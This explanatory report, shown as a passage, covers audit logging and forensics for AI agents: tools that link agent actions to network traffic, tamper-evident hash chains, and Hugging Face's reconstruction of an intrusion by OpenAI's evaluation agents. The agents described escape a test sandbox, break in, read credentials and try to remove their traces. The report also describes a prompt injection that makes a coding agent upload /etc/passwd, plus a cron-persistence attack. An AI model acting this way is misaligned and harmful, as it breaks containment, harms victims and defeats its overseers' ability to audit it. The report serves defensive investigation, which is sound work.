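Each of these three signals can fail. If the harness runs every command in the same shell, ancestry identifies the agent but not the reply that caused the action. A script that runs for ten minutes opens most of its connections after the time window has closed. Content matching fails if a script reads its addresses from a file. For a long script that does this, ancestry would be the only signal linking most of its connections to the agent, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that the three signals together establish causation "definitively".

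AgentSight then gives the matched events to a second language model, which looks for signs of an attack and returns an explanation with a confidence score. The alert can be useful, but the events themselves are better evidence than the model's interpretation of them. Bühler and colleagues point out that models used this way can give inconsistent answers, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead them.

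### Test cases and overhead

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the case most like an investigation, they told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events between the page visit and the upload, then merged them into 37. The second model rated the sequence as a likely attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

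The other two cases were closer to debugging. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six coding agents working on one project. The events showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files.

The first case shows that AgentSight can reconstruct an attack that Zheng and colleagues staged. They didn't check its matches against a known correct answer, so the case doesn't show how often AgentSight links a connection to the wrong reply. They also don't report a false alarm rate.

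They also timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without. The average slowdown was 2.9%. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the measurement with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs per task, and compared AgentSight with AgentLoupe, their own tool. Their figures for AgentSight also average 2.9%, although the results for individual tasks differ:

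| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The largest AgentSight figure in the table, 4.9%, is a difference of 1.1 seconds. Bao and colleagues note that on longer tasks, variation in network speed and in the number of model calls outweighs the time the tools add. The percentages are therefore rough, but neither set of measurements suggests that AgentSight would slow an agent noticeably.

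Storage could be a bigger problem, and neither paper measures it. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, a tool that saves every request stores the early messages many times. If each step adds 2 kilobytes, the hundredth request is 200 kilobytes, and all hundred total about 10 megabytes. An operator can avoid most of this by saving only what is new in each request.

### Actions that happen later

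Bao and colleagues identify a weakness in AgentSight's process filter. In their example, a compromised agent writes a script that gives an attacker remote control of the machine and adds it to cron, Linux's scheduler, to run every hour. The script connects to the attacker when cron starts it an hour later. The filter drops the event because cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and the connection also comes far too late for the time window.

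AgentLoupe handles this by giving each new prompt a number and tracking that number through processes and files. A child process inherits its parent's number. When a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. In the cron test, the number passed from the agent to the script, then to the process that cron started, and finally to the connection. In a second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and the agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

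Bao and colleagues leave a side-by-side test of these attacks for future work, so their claim that AgentSight would miss them is based only on its design. The claim is convincing for the cron attack, since the filter excludes cron by construction. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's numbers spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, all of those programs could inherit the agent's number, leaving the investigator with a long list of connections that had little to do with the agent.

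Agent-Warden, built by Cui and colleagues, also follows marks from process to file and from file to process. It doesn't read the model's messages or track connections, but it deals with a problem that affects any log of processes. Linux reuses process numbers, so a monitor that stores notes under a process's number may later apply them to an unrelated program with the same number. On newer kernels, Agent-Warden avoids this by attaching the mark to the kernel's own record of the process, which disappears when the process ends. Cui and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.2% to 3.5%.

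Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy avoids much of the matching by running each agent in its own isolated environment. An operator that gives every run its own machine knows which run opened each connection, and only has to work out which step was responsible. AgentSpy records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts, and fixed rules flag forbidden actions, such as reading a private key. The rules detected four of the five categories of attack tested, with no false alarms in 50 runs.

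### Passing an identifier with the request

An operator can also make the link in advance by attaching an identifier to each request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a header called `traceparent` for this purpose. With one of the standard's sample values, it looks like this:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
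```

The first two characters give the version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task. The next 16 identify the step that sent the request, so they change from step to step. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded this step. A tracing system that receives the header must include it in the requests it makes as a result, so the trace identifier can pass through a chain of services.

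The standard defines the identifier but not what to record with it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes common names for these records. A span called `invoke_agent` covers the agent's work on a task, `chat` covers one call to the model, and `execute_tool` covers one tool call. The spans can also contain identifiers for the agent and the conversation. In an example from Sentry, a monitoring company, the `chat` and `execute_tool` spans appear in order under one `invoke_agent` span, so a reader can see which model call came before which tool call. Some agents already produce such data. Claude Code, for example, can export records with the conversation identifier and the tool's name, according to the monitoring company Honeycomb.

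The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them as in development, and Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that a stable version had no public release date. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. The page for OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only links to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes as still in development.

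Field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions change between versions. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry advises existing tools to keep using the old version until the operator chooses the new one. An investigator searching a year of logs may therefore need to look for both names. The conventions also make the text of prompts optional, so a trace may show that the model was called but omit the prompt.

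### Where the identifier gets lost

The harness can add the header to requests it makes itself, such as a call to a remote tool server, but can't easily add it to requests from a script the model has written. It could place the identifier in an environment variable, but the script would have to read the variable and add its value to every request. A script written for a task such as downloading a price list probably won't do that.

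Even when a request includes the header, a proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS traffic can't log it.

The supplier's file store may ignore the header or start a new trace. Some operators may also want to remove the header before a request leaves their network. IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft on using these headers in a protocol for configuring network equipment, warns that they make it easier to track requests and their effects on other systems.

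Identifiers can also be missing because the operator never stored the trace. Many tracing systems keep only a sample to save money, and W3C gives one trace in 100 as an example. A sample that size is enough to find out why a service is slow, but an investigator looking for one particular upload would have a 1% chance of finding its trace.

Finally, an agent can send a false or reused identifier, so OpenShell treats identifiers from agents as untrusted. A match is strong evidence only if a component the agent can't influence added the identifier.

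### One request in three records

The following records are invented, but they contain the fields that the tools described so far can provide. In the first case, the retailer's harness adds the `traceparent` header to the curl command and the proxy decrypts the traffic. The table shortens the identifier.

| Record | Time | Contents | Trace identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14:02:07.12 | Run A, step 18: download `prices.xlsx` with curl | 4bf9…4736 |
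| Process record | 14:02:07.31 | Process 4127, curl, started by shell 4101 | 4bf9…4736, in the command line |
| Proxy log | 14:02:07.36 | 10.0.4.17 requested `/prices.xlsx` from files.supplier.example and received 4.1 MB | 4bf9…4736, in the header |

An investigator can start with the proxy entry, copy its identifier and search for it in the other two logs. The results all belong to run A's task, and the step identifier in the header narrows them down to step 18. The match would work even if the clocks were minutes apart.

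In the second case, the model writes its own download script, which doesn't send the header, and the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic. Another agent, run B, starts a script with the same name on the same machine 60 milliseconds later. Both scripts use the retailer's service account, `price-agent`.

| Record | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, run A | 14:02:07.12 | Run `python3 fetch.py` |
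| Transcript, run B | 14:02:07.18 | Run `python3 fetch.py` |
| Process record | 14:02:07.31 | Process 4127, python3, connected to the proxy |
| Process record | 14:02:07.33 | Process 4133, python3, connected to the proxy |
| Proxy log | 14:02:07.36 | 10.0.4.17 received 4.1 MB from files.supplier.example |
| Proxy log | 14:02:07.37 | 10.0.4.17 received 0.3 MB from files.supplier.example |

If only run A had been active, there would be one entry of each type and the match would be convincing. With two runs, the investigator has to decide which process belongs to which run. This is easy if each run has its own shell and the process record includes the parent's process ID. If a single harness process starts the scripts for both runs, the scripts have the same parent and the investigator can only guess from the times.

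The next step, matching the processes to the proxy entries, is harder. The proxy log contains the machine's address but no process numbers, and its two entries are only 10 milliseconds apart. The timestamps aren't enough to match them, because the second script may have reached the proxy first, and clocks on two machines can easily differ by more than 10 milliseconds. There are therefore two possible ways to pair the processes with the connections, and with five scripts running at once there would be 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

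The supplier's audit log shows that `price-agent` downloaded `prices.xlsx` and `payroll.xlsx` in the same second from the retailer's address. The retailer can use the file sizes to match each proxy entry to a file, but it still can't prove which run took the payroll file or whose request led to it. AgentSight would also have trouble, because both connections fall within the time window of both replies and the two commands are identical. Only process ancestry could separate them.

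A separate credential for each run would solve the problem. If the retailer can't arrange that, it can record the *source port*, the temporary number that the operating system assigns to an outgoing connection. Two simultaneous connections from one address to the same proxy can't have the same source port. If the process record and the proxy log both included the port, the investigator could pair their entries without relying on the times.

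Linux reuses process numbers. It also numbers the processes in a container separately, so process 4127 in the container normally has a different number on the host machine. A useful process record therefore includes the start time and the container's name.

### What a tool-call record should contain

Researchers have proposed several formats for recording tool calls so that investigators have the fields they need from the start. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a format called AgentTrace, which separates what the agent did, how it reasoned, and what data it exchanged with outside systems. Agents can add entries to the log but cannot read or change them.

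In their tests, they used a language model to check selected actions from recorded agent runs, some of them harmful. The recordings identified each browser click by the element's number on the page but had no field for the text of the button or link. In two harmful runs, the rules that selected actions for checking skipped the decisive click because the recordings didn't show what the agent had clicked on.

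*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a record for the receiving side. A gateway in front of an application logs every allowed, denied and failed call, with a standard code for the reason and an identifier for the agent's key. The log must not contain the key itself. If the supplier had such a gateway and gave each of the retailer's runs its own key, it could trace the payroll download to one run.

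Identifying the run doesn't show whether anyone had authorised the download. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential doesn't show whose authority the agent was using or for what task. The paper describes a tool call by seven elements: the chain of people and systems that delegated the authority, the operation, the target, the arguments, the permitted scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. For the payroll file, a record of these elements would show that an employee had asked for a price comparison and that the agent's permission covered only price lists.

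## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered: an IETF draft for agents

Suppose the supplier accuses the retailer's agent of taking the payroll file, and the retailer hands over an agent log with no entry for that download. Someone may have deleted the entry, or the software may never have written it. Cryptography can expose a deletion if the retailer prepared for one in advance, but an investigator needs a second record from another source to detect an entry that was never written. An IETF draft on agents requires protection against alteration but leaves most of the details to each operator.

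### What the draft requires

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) describes how operators can identify and authorise agents with existing standards instead of new protocols. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. That month, they asked an IETF working group on the identity of running software to adopt the draft. According to the IETF minutes, several speakers supported adoption and one, who thought the draft mixed up its definitions, opposed it. The group adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, and the first version under that name dates from September.

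The draft is still a working document. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a "MUST" in the draft applies to software that claims to follow the draft, but it creates no legal duty. Zhao quotes the September version on audit records, and the quoted wording is the same in the July version.

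Under that text, operators must be able to reconstruct what an agent did and what authorised it. They must keep durable logs of authorization decisions and of any later action to restrict access. The records must be tamper-evident and contain at least:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system that delegated the authority, if there was one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
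- the time, and an identifier for matching the request with other records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause.

From these fields, the supplier could learn which agent requested the payroll download and which employee it was working for, but might not learn the name of the file. Zhao observes that the required fields cover the action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The fields also describe authorization decisions, so a script that fetches a public web page without a credential may not produce an entry, though a proxy would still log the connection.

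Kasselman and colleagues don't specify a method for making records tamper-evident. How long records are kept depends on each operator's security policy. The operator also writes the agent's rules and decides how to assess compliance, although the rules must be versioned and open to review. Two operators could therefore both claim to follow the draft even if one keeps its records for five years and lets an outside auditor verify them, while the other deletes them after a week and is the only one able to check them.

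### A chain of three entries

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a *hash chain*. It uses hashes, the short values with which OpenShell detects changed program files. With a good hash function, H, nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same value. The logging software computes each new hash from the new record and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here r(i) is the text of record i, h(i-1) is the hash of the entry before it, and || joins the two end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

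The following three entries come from the retailer's imaginary log. The hashes are also invented and have only four characters, whereas SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64.

| i | Record r(i) | Previous hash h(i-1) | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07, run A downloaded `prices.xlsx` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:09, run A downloaded `payroll.xlsx` | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 14:02:15, run A sent a file to share.example | b940 | 23d8 |

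Suppose someone changes `payroll.xlsx` to `prices.xlsx` in the second record. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 51fa, but the log contains b940, so the auditor can tell that something was changed. If the forger also replaces b940 with 51fa, the second record passes the check but the third fails, because its hash, 23d8, was computed from b940.

But anyone who can write to the log can also recompute the third hash, because H is public and needs no secret key. The third hash becomes 9e07, and the whole chain then passes. An ordinary laptop could recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds.

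Removing the end of the log is easier still. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that there was a third.

### Checkpoints and write-once storage

To catch a rewritten or shortened chain, an outside auditor needs a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries so far. If the retailer had sent the auditor "3 entries, 23d8" at 14:03, it couldn't later present a log with two entries or a log ending in 9e07 without the auditor noticing. The checkpoint contains only a number and a short hash, so the retailer doesn't have to disclose its records until there is a dispute.

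| What happened to the log | Chain alone | Chain with a checkpoint held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed record 2 and left the hashes alone | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changed record 2 and recomputed the hashes | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone deleted entry 3 | Not detected | Detected |
| The software never recorded the download | Not detected | Not detected |

A *signed checkpoint* also has a digital signature, which the retailer makes with a private key and anyone can verify with the matching public key. The auditor can then prove that the checkpoint came from the retailer. A signed checkpoint still needs an outside copy, because otherwise the retailer could rewrite the log and sign a new checkpoint to match. The agent shouldn't have access to the key, because it could then do the same.

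Checkpoints protect only the entries that came before them. If an agent makes 720 calls an hour and its log gets one checkpoint an hour, someone could rewrite up to 720 recent entries unnoticed. With a checkpoint every minute, the number falls to about 12. Even if each checkpoint took up 200 bytes, a day of one-minute checkpoints would take less than 300 kilobytes, so there is little reason to use fewer.

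A plain chain is inconvenient when a dispute concerns one old entry, because the auditor has to process every record between that entry and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead, in a 2009 paper that Zhao cites. The auditor then needs only about 20 hashes to check one entry in a log of a million, and the retailer can keep the other records private.

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of exposing them. It accepts new files but blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting them before a set date. In the strictest versions, even the operator's administrator can't shorten that period. This helps protect stored entries if an agent or intruder takes over the machine that writes the log, but entries that haven't yet reached the storage are still vulnerable. The drawback is that the operator can't remove a password or a customer's personal data that ended up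 in the log by mistake.

### Entries that were never written

All of these methods protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that the entries are the ones the software originally wrote. A log can have integrity and still lack *completeness*, meaning an entry for every event that should have one.

For example, in August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, could summarise a file without leaving the usual record of that access in the customer's audit log. A hash chain over that log would have passed every check. Customers would have struggled to notice the gap, because Microsoft ran both the assistant and the log. A flow record from a customer's own network could have shown a connection to Microsoft but not which file Copilot had read. To find the missing entries, a customer would have needed its own list of what employees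 had asked Copilot to do.

Zhao mentions *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested the same problem in an agent's harness. They introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that the harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The hash chain would be expected to miss the faults if they were there before the software computed the hashes, since a chain only reveals later changes. The outside log's result is more informative, but it comes from a small number of faults that the researchers chose.

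### Why the second record has to come from someone else

Zhao argues that nobody can establish completeness from the agent's own log, however well protected, and gives a short proof. Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Zhao also assumes an independent party that accurately records everything passing through its system, such as a separate team that runs a mail gateway.

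An agent's log for one month shows two emails, both sent with a person's approval. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and left it out. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell whether every email had approval, so the verdict should be "undecidable". Signatures and outside checkpoints don't change this, because they protect only what was logged.

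Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One unapproved email in the gateway's log disproves it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email, and must check them all.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. That is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a particular policy. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance, through a separate server that issues permissions. The evidence consists of the agent's log, that server's log and the mail gateway's log. It leads to different verdicts for different emails:

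- One email passes. The server recorded an approval at 10:02:11, the gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and all three logs agree on the recipient and on the hash of the attachment.
- An email to a press address fails. The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server has no approval for it. Kasselman and colleagues likewise don't accept a click in the agent's interface as authorization on its own.
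- A third email is undecidable because the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao warns against calling this a violation, since there may have been an approval that no longer has a record.
- The gateway lists four emails with attachments, but the agent's log has only three. That log has a signature and an intact hash chain, and both verify.

The extra email shows that something is missing but not why. The agent may have sent it through a route that its harness didn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests fixing this by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

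The case is invented, so it doesn't show how well the method works in practice, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real logs. The proof doesn't depend on the case, but it requires the gateway to be accurate. An email that bypassed the gateway would be missing from both logs, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Comparing the agent's log with a network log

A proxy can serve the same purpose as the mail gateway for all of an agent's web requests, as long as the agent can't change the proxy's log or connect by another route. For example, the retailer could compare one hour of its price agent's log with the proxy's log. The proxy decrypts the traffic, so it can count individual requests.

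| Destination | Requests in the agent's log | Requests in the proxy log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 720 | 716 | −4 |
| Supplier's file store | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Exchange-rate service | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| File-sharing site | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **772** | **772** | **0** |

The totals are equal, but three of the four rows differ. The most worrying difference is the single request to the file-sharing site, which is missing from the agent's log. The three extra requests to the exchange-rate service are probably harmless if the proxy log shows three errors followed by three successes, because many programs retry a failed request without reporting it to the harness.

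The proxy may have dropped the entries for the four requests missing from its log when it was busy, as OpenShell's can. The requests may instead have bypassed the proxy, in which case the retailer can't rely on the proxy log for the other rows either. A retailer that looked only for extra connections would miss these gaps, so Zhao recommends comparing the logs in both directions. Looking up each proxy entry in the agent's log reveals actions that the agent's log left out, and looking up each agent entry in the proxy log reveals entries for requests that may never have happened.

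The counts in the file store row match, but both logs could still be missing entries. If the agent's log left out the payroll download and the proxy lost the entry for a different download, both would still show 40. The retailer has to match individual entries to rule that out, which is easier with a shared identifier. If the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, it can't count requests, so the retailer could only roughly compare the amount of data.

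Zhao suggests that every operator name a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The second record needs only the fields used in the comparison, which limits its size and the personal data in it. Zhao recommends that buyers ask any vendor advertising "tamper-proof logs" to identify the record that its agent doesn't write.

Whether a record is independent depends on whom the investigator suspects. The retailer's proxy log can expose an agent that hides its connections, but the retailer could edit both the proxy log and the agent's log before anyone compares them. In the dispute over the payroll file, the supplier would do better to start with its own file store's audit log, which neither the agent nor the retailer can edit.

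## Hugging Face: reconstructing an intrusion from the victim's logs

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, faced much the same task as the supplier. It had to work out what another company's agents had done in its systems, starting from its own logs.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. They got out of the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and opened files that appeared to be related to the benchmark. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

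Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whose agents these were. On 16 July, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the software looked like a harness for security research but that it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI had meanwhile found traces of the intrusion in its own records, and the two companies realized on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

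### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's machines constantly produce security telemetry, the log entries and warnings that might indicate an attack. People can't read it all, so a language model does the *triage*, sorting the entries and picking out those that deserve attention. According to Hugging Face, the alarm about the intrusion came from correlating several warnings. An unusual file read or a login from a new address often has an innocent explanation, but the two together on one machine are harder to explain.

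The alarm didn't bring a responder quickly enough. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the timeline, says that the system connected the signals but underestimated their severity and didn't alert the person on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that the signals were never combined into a single picture during the attack. Both summaries agree that several security systems had produced signals and that the severity rating was too low. More logging would probably not have helped, since the evidence was already there. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

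### Matching two sets of logs

Once the agents were out, Hugging Face had to determine what they had done. It had logs from its API, the worker machines that process uploaded datasets, and the containers in which the processing runs. These logs cover what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not elsewhere.

Hugging Face had a second source for that. Throughout the campaign, the agents had used an outside code sandbox, hosted by the cloud company Modal, as their base. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while it was working to stop the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's description of how its investigators identified shell commands and submitted evaluation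 answers in the sandbox logs, then matched these with entries in Hugging Face's own logs.

Suppose the sandbox log contains a command that sends a request to Hugging Face's API at 20:14:03. The API log should contain the request a moment later. If the API accepted it, the worker's log should contain a job, and the container's log should show what the job ran. A refusal in the API log means the attempt failed there. If the worker ran a job with no matching command in the sandbox log, part of the sandbox log is missing or the command came from somewhere else.

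Neither set of logs was entirely safe from the agents. They had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have edited its records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September, reports that they tried to remove traces of their work. They also gained administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's server clusters. An action recorded in both sets of logs is therefore much better established than one recorded in only one, because the agents would have had to plant matching entries in both to fake it.

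The match connects a command with its effect, but it doesn't identify the agent. According to ZenML, each new sandbox started with a fresh identity and a random host name, so two sandboxes run by one agent could look like two unrelated machines. Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", in the singular. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used OpenAI's transcripts to find that about 700 agents had taken part.

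### Reading the encoded content

Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted the data they were moving. Hugging Face used a language model to help recover the encryption key, which was scattered through the logs, and decode most of the payloads.

According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that the company found after decoding. If the agents had taken 100 credentials, an investigator who stopped at the plain search would have replaced 25 and left the other 75 in use, without realizing they were in the logs.

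Hugging Face could decode this material only because somebody had stored it. Flow records or hashes of the requests wouldn't have been enough. This is an argument for keeping some payloads, at least for a short time and on the systems most exposed to outsiders, despite the risk of logging passwords.

### About 17,600 recovered actions

The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* puts the exact total at 17,613 actions, which the investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. That is fewer than three actions per cluster. noze lists the daily counts:

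| Day | Recovered actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face's systems and widening access |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out and cleaning up |

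The agents took 4,914 actions, more than a quarter of the total, in the first two days, before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. Without the sandbox logs, the company would probably have known little about these actions.

The 17,613 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover. Divided among 700 agents, they come to about 25 each over four and a half days. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds makes 25 in about two minutes. Even if some of the agents contributed very little and much of their work never touched Hugging Face or the sandbox, the real number of actions was probably far higher. The count can be used to compare this intrusion with another only if the investigators in both cases had similar logs and counted actions in the same way.

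Most of the recovered actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, so the total is mainly a count of attempts. To tell which attempts succeeded, an investigator needs the outcome of each call and sometimes its arguments. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud provider included an option that simulates the action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign of caution. If the log had recorded only the name of each operation, these requests would have looked like attempts to destroy something.

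Hugging Face's controls blocked some of the attempts. Dubach notes 84 blocked operations against the company's stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

### Why hosted models refused the evidence

Hugging Face used language models for much of this work because its staff couldn't realistically go through more than 17,000 events by hand. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The requests included many real attack commands, so the providers' safety measures blocked them. Hugging Face said those measures couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. noze and ZenML both identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

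The company switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. Besides decoding payloads, the model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, separate real damage from decoy activity and build an interface for browsing the events. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of days.

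Decoding is easy to check because, according to noze, the agents' messages contained a checksum, a short value computed from the content. An investigator can use it to confirm a decoded message without trusting the model that decoded it. The model's conclusions about which actions were decoys are less reliable, because they are judgements based on text that hostile agents wrote. Bühler and colleagues' warning about misleading text applies here, so a person should at least check the events behind any important conclusion.

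Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. An operator that uploads its logs to an outside provider creates another copy of every password in them, possibly before anyone has replaced those passwords.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. noze adds that they should name the model in their response plan and test it in advance. A realistic test would use old attack logs in their original format, because a model that can summarise ordinary error messages may still misread an encoded payload or refuse to analyse it. Organisations also need enough suitable hardware to run the model, which Hugging Face had but many smaller companies lack.

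Investigators can only use a model to analyse logs they have. Hugging Face obtained the sandbox logs while trying to stop the attack, but other victims may not be able to. Dubach recommends that organisations running such evaluations record model actions, tool calls, logins and network events using a common clock, and have a tested way to contact anyone their agents affect. Potential victims can prepare by finding out whom to call at their cloud providers and what records those providers keep.

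### What "no evidence" can mean

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, another security benchmark. The only customer records they had read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The company found no sign of several worse outcomes, and the value of each negative finding depends on how it was reached:

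| Negative finding | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agents didn't alter the internal database | Its audit log for the whole period, with no write from the machines concerned | Writes from other machines |
| They didn't copy the database in bulk | Flow logs | Small transfers |
| They didn't alter published packages and container images | Comparison with the expected hashes | Changes to other files; anything they only read |
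| They didn't ship an unauthorised software change | Review of the source code repositories | What they read; the fact that they had permission to make changes |

The package check is the strongest because it doesn't depend on logs, so it remains valid even if the agents tampered with them.

The other findings rest partly on the absence of something, so an investigator has to ask how likely the log was to contain an entry if the event had happened. Let *p* be the probability of the event before anyone looks at the log, and *c* the chance that the log would reveal it. If the log never contains false entries, the probability that the event happened even though the log has no sign of it is:

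```
p(1 - c) / [ p(1 - c) + (1 - p) ]
```

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents took a certain credential. If the log would reveal 95% of such thefts, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would reveal only 25%, which is the share of secrets that the plain search found, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 16%. The investigator could truthfully write "no evidence of theft" in both cases.

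The value of *c* depends on the question as well as the log. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security vendor Delinea, reports that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from the database in its flow logs. Flow logs are good evidence of that, but they are poor evidence of whether the secret with 136 keys was taken, because even at 300 bytes per key it would take up only about 40 kilobytes, less than many web pages. Dubach likewise points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs doesn't mean that no data left the database.

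Small changes in wording can also make a finding broader than its evidence. noze writes that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches in the source code, but it describes a pull request that the agents opened to probe the company's automated build system. A pull request proposes a change for others to accept, and normally requires a branch with at least one commit. Dubach writes that no unauthorised change shipped, which is consistent with the agents having opened a pull request.

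When logs are incomplete, it is safer to assume that the agents took everything they could have read. According to ZenML, Hugging Face replaced credentials even for server clusters that the agents hadn't directly accessed, and rebuilt its core clusters from scratch. This takes more work than replacing only the credentials found in the logs, but it protects the company against thefts that left no record.

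### From the July 16 notice to the July 27 timeline

The first notice came three days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, and the timeline eleven days after that. The company knew much more by then:

| Question | 16 July notice | 27 July timeline, with later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | An agent system running an unknown model | OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation |
| How long did it last? | Movement between internal systems "over a weekend" | About four and a half days in all, two and a half inside Hugging Face |
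| What data did the agents access? | A limited set of internal datasets; effect on customers still under review | Five customer datasets and data about searches |
| What else did they reach? | Several credentials and server clusters | Also an internal database and source code, with permission to change it |
| Did they tamper with public models or datasets? | No evidence of it | Not affected |

The notice was accurate about what Hugging Face had and hadn't yet established, but a reader could easily have taken "internal datasets" to mean that customers' files were safe. The notice left open whether customers' files were affected, and eleven days later five customer datasets were known to be.

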